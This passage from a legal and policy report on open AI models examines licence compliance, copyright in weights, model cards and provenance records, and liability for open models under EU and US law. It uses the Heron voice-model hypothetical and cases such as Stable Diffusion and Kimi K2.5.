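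In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether the files of models with a permissive label included what the licence says must accompany every copy. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, dropped those without likes, and traced the rest back to their training data and forward to applications on GitHub. They kept only the chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label (BSD is another short permissive licence). This left 4,077 models.

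A program called ScanCode searched each model's licence files and description, and found at least 90% of the licence text for 171 models and a copyright notice for 197. Only 132 models, or 3.2%, had both. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 datasets and models from fifteen prominent publishers had both. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications had both, perhaps because GitHub's users are accustomed to adding a licence file, whereas Hugging Face lets a publisher pick a licence as a label on the model's page.

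Even when a model had the right documents, applications that used it rarely credited it. Jewitt and colleagues checked 2,104 links from such models to applications and found that the application included the model's copyright notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%.

The sample covers only models whose publishers had declared their training data, which most publishers don't do. ScanCode can also miss text in an unusual place, although a check on 1,089 repositories suggested that this was too rare to explain the result.

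The legal effect of the missing documents is less clear. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, argue that reuse may fall outside the licence and leave the user with no permission. That seems too pessimistic when a model's owner has labelled it "MIT" on the model's page. The owner has clearly invited people to use it on those terms, and a court would probably be reluctant to let the owner sue them for doing so. The risk is greater when someone else fine-tunes the model and uploads the result without the original notice, because that person has broken the one condition MIT imposes.

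Labels can also hide unusual terms. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* puts the Kimi K2 licence, which has a display rule, in the "Permissive" category, so a company that checks only the category would miss the rule. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.6*, a page for a later Moonshot model, names Nvidia's own licence as the one governing the model and lists the modified MIT licence under "Additional Information", so a customer could easily read only the Nvidia licence.

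### Who can enforce a licence

A publisher whose licence is broken can sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. A copyright claim is usually more useful because it works against anyone who copies the model without permission, even if they never accepted the licence terms, and a court may order them to stop. A contract claim works only against someone who accepted the terms. It usually compensates for lost money, and a publisher who gave the model away may struggle to show that it lost any.

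Courts have enforced open-source licences through copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied part of a hobbyist's open-source model-railway software without the credits that the licence required. A US appeals court held that the credits were a condition of the permission, so leaving them out could be copyright infringement. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a Paris appeals court ordered a telecoms company to pay substantial damages for violating an open-source licence. Jewitt and colleagues cite both cases in the 2026 audit as warnings to people who redistribute models. But both cases involved code that people had written, and nobody doubted that copyright applied to it.

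Normally only the copyright owner or someone with exclusive rights can bring a copyright claim. For Kimi K2.5 that is presumably Moonshot, the only company its licence names. It is much less clear for Stable Diffusion 1.x, whose licence named Rombach, Esser "and contributors", which could mean almost anyone on the project. Employers often own the rights in what their employees make at work, so Runway might own Esser's share. Stability also once claimed version 1.5 as its own.

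A dispute over credit can help someone who has broken the licence. If Runway had sued a company for using version 1.5 in a way that the licence forbids, the company could have demanded proof that Runway owned the model, and used Stability's claim and CompVis's research as evidence that it didn't. In the United States, one co-owner can also give non-exclusive permission without asking the others, so the company might have obtained permission from Stability instead.

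Users and victims are in a weaker position than a disputed owner, because the licence usually gives them no rights to enforce. One attempt to change this for ordinary software was a California lawsuit filed in 2021, in which the non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy argued that, as a buyer of Vizio televisions, it could enforce the licence on the open-source software inside them. The father in the Heron example would find it difficult to make a similar argument. He could say that the ban on impersonation existed to protect people like him, but he would have to show that the startup and its users meant him to be able to enforce it.

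### Whether copyright protects weights

It is also unclear whether weights qualify for copyright, so there may be no copyright owner. American law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to recognise copyright in a picture whose only named author was a machine. Engineers choose a model's design, training data and settings, but software calculates the value of each weight.

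The case against copyright in model weights seems somewhat stronger than the case for it, at least in the United States. The best reply to it is that engineers resemble photographers, who don't place every speck of colour in a photograph but get copyright because they choose the subject, the angle and the light. Engineers make many choices too, but they can't predict the individual weights and wouldn't recognise them afterwards, whereas a photographer can see how those choices affect the picture. The cost of training doesn't help the case for copyright, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright.

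The answer may differ in other countries. When a computer generates a work without a human author, British law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, though the government has considered abolishing this rule. If the rule covers weights, a funder such as Stability might have a better claim to Stable Diffusion than under American law, since paying for the computers was arguably one of those arrangements. The European Union also protects databases separately, but that protection rewards investment in collecting existing material. It may not cover weights, because training creates new numbers.

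If copyright doesn't protect weights, a publisher has to rely mainly on contract. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from its official pages, which helps to establish a contract. Someone who gets a compressed copy from another account may never have accepted any terms. Trade secret law doesn't help either, because the publisher has made the weights public. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, cited in the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, argue that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile for reasons like these.

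People usually write at least part of the code that comes with a model, so copyright can protect that code even if the weights are free for anyone to copy. Moonshot's licence is worded for "Software", and a court might enforce its terms for the code but not for the weights.

### Disclaimers and injured third parties

All five licences provide the model "as is" and reject liability for harm. The disclaimer in the MIT text, which Moonshot copied, covers "any claim", including claims in tort. Tort law covers wrongs such as negligence, and an injured person can sue under it without having a contract with whoever caused the harm. A publisher might take the disclaimer to mean that it can't be sued.

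A disclaimer is a term between the publisher and the person who uses the model. If a phone company built Heron into an app, found that the voices were poor and asked for compensation, the startup that released Heron could rely on the disclaimer because the phone company had accepted the model on those terms. Statutes sometimes limit what a disclaimer can exclude, however.

The father never downloaded Heron or agreed to its licence, so the startup's agreement with the fraudster can't remove his right to sue. He still has to prove his case, and the startup may have good defences. It could argue that it owed him no duty of care, or that the fraudster's crime was the real cause of his loss. These defences come from negligence law and would be available even if Heron had no licence.

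The licence could still be evidence in the father's case. The startup could cite its ban on impersonation as a sensible precaution, and the father could cite the same ban as proof that the startup foresaw the fraud.

Meta's licence goes further by requiring users to cover claims brought against Meta over those users' use of Llama. A victim can still sue Meta, and if the victim wins, Meta can ask the user to reimburse it. That may work against a large company but is useless against an anonymous fraudster.

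### The case for and against use restrictions

Supporters of licences such as OpenRAIL-M argue that the people who release a powerful model should not let everyone use it without limits. A ban on a particular use gives the publisher grounds to object and gives a host a reason to remove a derivative without waiting for a court. It can also influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A hospital is likely to take notice if a model's licence forbids medical advice, even if nobody would sue it.

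That example also shows a drawback of such bans, since a hospital might have tested the model carefully and have a good use for it. Broad bans can discourage responsible users, and vague ones leave them unsure what they may do. A model with such bans also fails the usual definition of open source, and its terms may conflict with those of other components in the same product. Much of what the licences forbid, such as fraud and child abuse, is already a crime, so the bans do little to deter anyone willing to break the law.

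Stable Diffusion 1.5 became the most popular base model among offenders making child abuse images, even though its licence banned using it to harm minors. A publisher therefore can't treat such a ban as a substitute for screening the training data or testing the model. The ban may still have deterred some people, but nobody knows how many.

Use restrictions are probably worth having if they are short, specific and aimed at serious harms, mainly because hosts and legitimate companies may act on them. But publishers have little reason to enforce them. A publisher that tracks down someone using its model for harassment pays for the investigation and the lawyers, while most of the benefit goes to the victim. Publishers have more reason to enforce attribution requirements. Moonshot, for example, benefits when a popular product displays Kimi's name, and its employees complained within about a day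 of Composer 2's launch.

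## What do model cards reveal about a model's origin?

The model card is usually the first place people look to find out who made an open model, and from what. The publisher writes the card, and often nobody else checks it. Cards can still be important evidence. In the Getty case, the High Court of Justice relied on them to list subsets of LAION-5B that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Stability's witness on the subject, its head of data strategy, had joined in October 2023 and knew little about the datasets behind the earlier models.

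### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to expose a model's failures before they hurt people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she could not have learned this beforehand from anything published with such systems. The proposed card had nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, how the developer measured performance, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats. The results mattered most, because developers were supposed to report them separately for groups such as older men or darker-skinned women.

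The card was also supposed to name the model's developer and give an address for questions. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek remedies. But their template had no field for a base model. One of their two example cards describes a smile detector as "pretrained for face recognition then fine-tuned", without naming the earlier model. They also let developers withhold details of the training data, and their other example card, for a detector of toxic comments, lists that data as proprietary. They accepted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writers, and recommended outside audits too.

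### What a card on Hugging Face contains

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the card as a text file with two parts. The first is a short block of labels that software can read, including the licence, the datasets and an entry called "base_model". If someone fine-tunes Heron on Welsh radio and puts Heron's address in that entry, Hugging Face links the Welsh model to Heron and lists it among Heron's derivatives. The uploader can also state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. If they don't, the site infers it.

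None of those four types covers distillation, so a model card has no standard place to list a student model's teacher. The entry also points to a page rather than a particular file, so if Heron's startup later replaced the weights on that page, a reader couldn't tell from the entry which weights the Welsh model started from.

The second part is ordinary prose, for which Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* suggests headings. The template has separate lines for the people who built the model, those who funded it or provided computing power, and those who put it online, as well as for the card's authors and a contact. Ideally, the developer, the project's organiser and someone who studies technology's effects on society would write the card together. However, many of the lines are optional, and Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that cards themselves "are not a requirement".

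Errors and gaps therefore remain until somebody notices them. In *Add base_model metadata*, a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed adding the missing parent to one model's page, and another user accepted the change. Some developers have documentation duties under the EU's AI Act, but most people who leave the entry blank face no consequences. Errors and gaps instead hurt people who rely on the card. For example, researchers often treat declared parents as the correct answers when they evaluate statistical tests of ancestry, so a false entry can make a good test look wrong.

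### Three Stable Diffusion cards

The cards for Stable Diffusion became less informative about origin as Stability took over the model.

| | CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* | Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* | Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser | Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser | Stability AI |
| Funder | Not named | Not named | Not named |
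| Training data | Named subsets of LAION-5B | A filtered subset of LAION-5B | Not given |
| Training steps and hardware | Given | Given | Not given |
| Warning about the data | Adult material | Adult, violent and sexual content | None |
| Authors of the card | Rombach and Esser | Rombach, Esser and David Ha | Not named |

The first card names the dataset for each stage of training and gives enough detail to estimate how many pictures the developers used. Its section estimating carbon emissions lists the computers' location as Amazon's "US-east" region, an early sign that Getty would struggle to show that any of the training took place in Britain. But the card leaves out that Stability paid for the computing. CompVis thanked Stability on its GitHub page instead.

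The second card adds that Stability filtered the data with LAION's detector for unsafe images. It is adapted from the first card and seems to retain some of the old text. It names Esser as a developer, although he worked at Runway and Stability's own staff trained version 2. The emissions section is still headed "Stable Diffusion v1", though the number of computing hours has changed.

A more serious inconsistency concerns the amount of training data. Both cards give the number of pictures the model processed between adjustments of its weights as 32 × 8 × 2 × 4 = 2,048. In the first card, the 2 matches the number of batches the software processed before each adjustment. The second card lists that number as 1 but keeps the 2 in the multiplication. It is therefore unclear whether the first 550,000 training steps covered 1.1 billion pictures or about 560 million.

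The third card gives much less detail. The High Court of Justice noted that the XL cards no longer described how Stability had trained the models, or mentioned adult, violent or sexual content in the data. Both sides in the case agreed that every version had used subsets of LAION-5B, so the omission didn't mean Stability had switched to another source. The XL card links to a technical report, but someone who read only the card would have no reason to ask about LAION.

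The XL card does reveal part of the model's ancestry. It lists OpenAI's CLIP as one of two text encoders, so Stability brought back a component it had removed from version 2.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 in July 2023, six months after Getty Images sued the company. The lawsuit may be why its model card contains so little about training data, but there could be other reasons, including competition.

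A card can also disappear along with its model. Stability's Hugging Face pages for version 2 later became unavailable, and the record now depends partly on copies hosted by other users. In August 2026 one copy, *stable diffusion 2 base*, still included the description of the training data. Another repository, webui's *stable-diffusion-2-1*, has only the notice "No model card".

### How complete the records are

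*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the public model cards it examined differed substantially from the original proposal. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that publishers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Even a detailed training section may not reveal a model's origin, because it can list technical settings without naming the data. The study also found that better cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives publishers some reason to write them.

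Ancestry is harder to measure. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) collected the base-model entries up to March 2025. Its column for the type of relationship contains eleven values, but Hugging Face's documentation lists four, which suggests that people don't fill it in consistently. Nobody could check all the models by hand, because by that month the site had more than 1.4 million, up from about half a million in February 2024, according to *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face*.

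A model trained from random weights has no parent to declare, so counting blank entries would not show how many parents are missing. Running ancestry tests on a random sample of models with blank entries would give a better estimate.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led team, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It covers all their public documents, not just model cards. The average score out of 100 was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing. The latest drop probably exaggerates the decline, since the team had changed the questions and added companies, but it gives no reason to think that disclosure is improving.

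Outside reviewers can fill some gaps in model cards, but they also make mistakes. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* examines SOLAR-10.7B, the 2023 model from Upstage, the company later accused over Solar Open 100B. The entry names Mistral-7B as the base model, notes that Mistral disclosed nothing about its training data, and rates Upstage's card as partial. Upstage described its fine-tuning data only in terms such as "Alpaca-style dataset". The entry wrongly gives the base model's licence as Meta's; Mistral released it under Apache 2.0.

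### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can search. Companies already use these lists for ordinary software, so they can look up which products contain a component when someone finds a flaw in it. The two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models and datasets. An entry can include the component's supplier, version and licence, and a hash like those that child-protection groups use to recognise known images.

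If every model card had listed the model's training datasets, a host could have searched for models trained on LAION-5B and contacted their publishers the day Stanford reported abuse images in the dataset. If each card had also linked to the parent model's card, the host could have found later descendants, such as a fine-tune of a fine-tune.

LAION-5B is a dataset of links, so a hash of it would identify the list but not the pictures behind the links, which can change or vanish. To identify the pictures, the trainers would have to hash each one as they downloaded it. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the roughly 485 million pictures in Stable Diffusion's first training stage would take up less than 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A child-protection group could then have compared those hashes with its own list and found any exact copies of known abuse images.

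Because the developer writes the bill of materials, a company can hide a parent model by leaving it off. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that buyers could ask for a bill of materials and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk.

### Signatures

A cryptographic signature lets people check that files haven't changed since somebody signed them. Heron's startup would list a hash of every file and sign the list with a secret key. Anyone could then download the files, recompute the hashes, and use the startup's public key to check the signature. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and the check would fail. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way.

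The father in the Heron story, or his lawyer, could use the signature to show that the fraudster's version was not the file the startup released. The startup could then no longer be blamed for removing the watermark. The signature would also help users avoid tampered copies.

A signature proves that a file is unchanged and, provided that nobody stole the key, who signed it, but not that the signer's account of the model's ancestry is true. A company could download one of Alibaba's Qwen models, rename it, describe it as trained from scratch, and sign both the weights and the description, and the signature would be valid. A signature also wouldn't have settled the argument over Stable Diffusion 1.5, because everyone knew that Runway had published the file and the companies disagreed about whether it was entitled to.

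Signed statements are more useful when each developer includes the hash of the parent file, because readers can then trace a model's declared ancestry back to exact versions. Hugging Face's base-model entry doesn't allow this. The statements could still be false, but signers couldn't change them later without being noticed or easily deny having made them.

### Training logs

Preserved training records are the best of the three kinds of evidence about where weights came from. They include the settings, the order of the data, the error at each step and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Upstage used such records to answer the accusation that it had copied a Chinese model.

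An auditor can test a model's saved checkpoints by rerunning parts of its training. Suppose Heron's startup kept a checkpoint from step 10,000 and another from step 10,100. The auditor could load the first, train it for 100 steps on the recorded data, and see whether the result nearly matches the second. Small differences are normal because chips don't always round numbers in the same way. By repeating this at random points, and checking that the earliest checkpoint looks random, the auditor could test the whole history without repeating all of the training. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2021, called "proof-of-learning". Other researchers have since found ways to forge such proofs, so it matters that the developer commits to the records early, for instance by publishing their hashes during training.

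Genuine logs can show that the startup trained Heron on certain recordings, but not whether it had permission to use them or who first collected them.

### A record of who did what

None of these methods gives a victim someone to contact. A separate statement of contribution and responsibility could do that, and it could be short. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) had a related aim, which was to score shared models by how visible the contributions behind them are. A record for Heron might look like this:

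| Role | Who | What they did and could decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data assembler | The volunteers | Collected and transcribed 100,000 hours of podcasts and audiobooks; did not ask the speakers | Dataset version and hashes |
| Trainer | The startup's engineers and a doctoral student | Trained Heron 1.0 from random weights, using the university group's method | Logs and checkpoints, open to an auditor |
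| Funder | The foundation | Paid for the chips; had no veto over the release | Grant agreement |
| Releaser | The startup | Chose the date, the licence and the watermark; could have cancelled the release | Signature on the files |
| Maintainer | The startup, for two years after release | Fixes faults and updates this record; nobody has agreed to take over afterwards | Dated commitment |
| Contact for harm | The startup's safety office | Answers complaints within five working days and passes them on to the right party | A monitored address |

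The row naming the maintainer may be the most useful. By August 2024, neither Stability nor Runway accepted that it was maintaining Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people were downloading millions of times a month. A record like this would have made the lack of a maintainer obvious, and Hugging Face could have stopped promoting the model until someone took on the role.

The stranger who removed Heron's watermark should keep the original record and add his own, listing himself as the new version's trainer and releaser. He probably wouldn't, but a host could at least make the altered version harder to find by refusing to feature any voice-copying model without a working contact.

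### Costs, secrets and lawsuits

A small team that knows its own history could fill in the table in an afternoon. Keeping checkpoints costs more. Solar Open 100B has 102 billion weights, so at two bytes each a checkpoint is about 204 gigabytes, and a hundred of them take up about 20 terabytes. Storing that costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model. An auditor who wants to replay the training also needs the training software's internal state at each checkpoint. That state can be several times larger than the weights, but the developer could keep it for only a few checkpoints.

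Hugging Face could require the table only from the fewer than 50,000 repositories that account for nearly all its downloads, since requiring it from every hobbyist would be unreasonable.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing the data recipe, but not to naming the funder or the maintainer. A developer that keeps its full list of training data private could still publish a hash of the list on release day. If a court or an auditor later asked for the list, they could use the hash to check whether the developer had altered it, but not whether it was complete to begin with.

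Legal risk is the strongest objection to disclosing data sources. Robert Kneschke could find his photograph in LAION-5B and sue because LAION had published the dataset. A developer that keeps its sources secret is harder to sue, so disclosure can put honest developers at a disadvantage. The volunteers' row in the example record includes an admission that they didn't ask the speakers, which a narrator's lawyer could use in a lawsuit.

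This is a good reason to apply the same requirement to competing developers, so that the candid ones don't suffer for it, but a weaker reason to leave things out of a voluntary card. Getty established that Stability had used LAION even though the XL card omitted it. Because of the omission, companies choosing an image generator in 2023 no longer saw a warning that its training data contained sexual and violent pictures.

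## Who is liable for an open model under the law in force?

An injured person can lose a lawsuit because of a gap in a model's records. To get compensation, they generally have to identify a defendant, show that the defendant was careless or supplied a defective product, and prove that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules make some of this easier to prove when the product is software. The rules help much less if the victim can't find out where a model came from.

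### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the damage. Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every precaution. However, American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which means much of the argument about care still applies.

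Suppose the father in the Heron story traces the fraudulent call to a voice model with an unfamiliar name and an empty model card. If he doesn't know that it descends from Heron, he has no reason to sue the startup that released Heron. He could find out through an ancestry test, but he would need an expert, a copy of the weights and some idea of which models to compare.

Courts have occasionally helped people who couldn't identify the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her illness on a drug her mother had taken while pregnant, but she couldn't show who had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let her sue several manufacturers and divided the damages by market share. This approach worked because the manufacturers all made the same drug. Voice models differ in design and safeguards, so the father would struggle to rely on the ruling.

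The father also has to show what the defendant did wrong. The startup gave Heron a watermark and a stranger removed it, but the altered file contains no record of that, so the father could end up accusing the startup of leaving out a safeguard it had supplied. On causation, the startup could argue that someone else's later training made the model good enough to fool him. To test this, an expert would have to compare the model with its earlier version, which is impossible without knowing which version that was.

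Proof of damage depends less on a model's origin, though an audiobook narrator who suspects that the volunteers used her voice must show that her recordings were in the dataset. The father lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and English and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence.

### The AI Act's duties for model providers

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that supply AI and does not give victims compensation. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate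 language or turn text into images or video.

Stable Diffusion 1.x, the image model most popular among child abuse offenders, probably falls just short of the threshold and may therefore be entirely outside these rules. Mostaque said its training took 150,000 hours on A100 chips, each of which can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second. That gives a theoretical maximum of 1.7 × 10²³ operations. To reach the threshold, the chips would have had to run at about 60% of their top speed, and chips in large training runs are usually slower than that.

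Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations.

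Publishers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and their licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land. A publisher loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data in return for access, unless it collects the data for security. Llama 4's licence probably doesn't qualify because the largest companies need separate permission from Meta.

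This exemption makes sense for a model's design, which anyone can inspect once the model is public, but less so for its history, because downloading the weights doesn't reveal who trained them or on what data. The remaining duty to summarise the training content provides some of this information, but a summary need not list every source.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Victims receive none of this money. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped them, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

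### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. Slaughter and May describe the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative sign of this is that the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If B is the computing for the base model and M is the computing for the modification, the threshold is

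M > B / 3

This is the same as saying that the base model accounts for less than three quarters of the total.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. On that figure, Cursor's training used about three times as much computing as the base model, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, would therefore be the provider of a new model.

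The example assumes that Robinson counted computing the same way as the Commission, and that he left out failed experiments and the computing used to run the finished model. It also assumes that his "base" covers all of Kimi K2.5's training, that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model despite its focus on code, and that Anysphere supplies it in the EU. The margin is wide enough that modest differences in counting wouldn't change the answer.

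Composer 2 may also have been trained with enough computation for the Act to presume systemic risk. Judging by its published figures, Moonshot appears to have trained Kimi K2.5 on roughly 30 trillion tokens, with 32 billion weights active for each one. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If this was a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total was about 2.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the Act's threshold.

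Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Moonshot would remain responsible for Kimi K2.5 itself. When another company builds a developer's model into a product for the EU, the developer keeps its duties unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, PPC Land reports.

The threshold works reasonably well for companies like Anysphere, but it measures how much computing a modifier uses rather than how dangerous the result is. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion for 48 hours on one comparable chip uses about 0.03% of the original computing. That can be enough to specialise the model in sexual pictures of one person. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and most harmful fine-tunes won't be among those exceptions.

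### The new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective software, including AI systems, even if they were not at fault. This applies whether people download the software or use it online.

The directive covers products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

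A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until each country writes it into national law, and many countries are late. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others had drafts (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden's government proposed that its law start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). An Austrian victim may have to rely on the old law for a while, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

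Stable Diffusion 1.5, Solar Open 100B and Kimi K2.5 were released too early for the new rules to apply, so the old rules still govern them. It was never clear whether the old rules covered downloaded software. But a derivative released after the deadline can count as a new product and so fall under the new rules.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would normally cover a university that posts a model for other researchers. It would not cover a company that charges for its model, or that takes personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether it covers a company like Stability, which gave its model away to attract customers for its paid services. The preamble treats products supplied free in a sponsoring campaign as commercial, which suggests that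 promotional releases may also count as commercial. It also describes free software as having openly shared source code that users can modify, so a publisher that releases only weights might not qualify for the exclusion even if it has no commercial purpose.

A publisher could also argue that weights aren't a product. The preamble says that information is not a product, and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. Weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. But the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, and it would be odd for a company to escape liability by supplying the most important part of such a system in a separate file. The publisher's argument is stronger for weights released alone than for weights released with working code.

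| Party | When it can be liable | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It developed the defective product, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it | A phone company that sells a voice app built on Heron |
| Component maker | Its defective component made the whole product defective | The startup, if it released Heron commercially |
| Modifier | It substantially changed a product outside the original maker's control and then supplied it commercially | A company that sells an altered Heron |
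| Importer | It brought a product from outside the EU to the EU market | A French company that distributes an American voice model |
| Distributor | No liable party in the EU is identifiable, and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | A shop that sells software from an unnamed developer |

Credit can matter more here than it did in London, where Stability didn't become the publisher by calling the model "our" model. According to the preamble, a company that puts its brand on a product can be liable as a manufacturer, because the brand suggests that the company helped make the product or stands behind it. If a company lets a university release a model under the company's trademark, a victim could argue that the company presented itself as the manufacturer. A foundation named only as a funder hasn't presented itself that way.

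If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's non-commercial free software into a product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that software and the volunteer is not. For example, if the volunteers behind Heron's dataset had also written a free audio library and the phone company had used it in its app, the company would be liable for the library's defects.

### Whether a licence to modify is consent

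A modification counts as substantial if EU or national safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning Heron to speak Welsh probably wouldn't count, but training it to imitate one named person might. The case for counting it would be weaker if the maker had foreseen impersonation.

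The original maker is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which under the directive includes one that the maker "authorises or consents to". An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, so the directive, read literally, could make the publisher of an open model liable for defects that strangers introduce by fine-tuning it.

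A court probably wouldn't adopt the literal reading. Under the preamble, merely making it technically possible to connect a component is not consent to it, although a licence also gives legal permission. The literal reading would also defeat much of the point of treating an independent modifier as a new manufacturer. A more sensible reading would require the publisher to have consented to the particular modification, for instance by promoting it. No court has decided this, so publishers with commercial releases have reason to be careful about which derivatives they recommend.

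### Evidence and shared liability

The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

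These rules should put defendants at a greater disadvantage when training records are missing. But they include no presumption about who made the product, so a victim must already have a defendant before using them. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A victim who sues the company that altered a model may learn from that company's files where it got the weights, but can't use the directive to demand the original developer's logs unless that developer is also a defendant.

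When several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The one that pays can then try to recover a share from the others. A manufacturer can agree to waive this right against a small software firm, but the victim's claim is not reduced by such a waiver, a licence disclaimer or a third party's contribution to the harm.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. The father who sent money to the fraudster would get nothing under it, even if he could prove that Heron was defective.

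### The United States

American victims mostly rely on state common law, the rules judges developed through earlier cases. Courts haven't settled whether a model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product claims continue. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided her claims.

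The claim against Google depended on more than its having supplied something useful. Under American law, a component maker is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. A publisher that posts weights and has no contact with the people who use them has a good defence to the second kind of claim. It can also argue that a user's crime was the real cause of the harm, but that defence is weaker if the crime was predictable.

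Hosts have more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Hugging Face could use it against a claim that it failed to remove another person's model file. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and it doesn't protect anyone who helped create the harmful content. A host that runs the model on its own computers, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, is therefore in a weaker position, because those computers generate the picture. Courts haven't settled whether that makes the host a creator.

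Three state laws are often mentioned in arguments about AI liability, but only one directly affects an ordinary victim's lawsuit.

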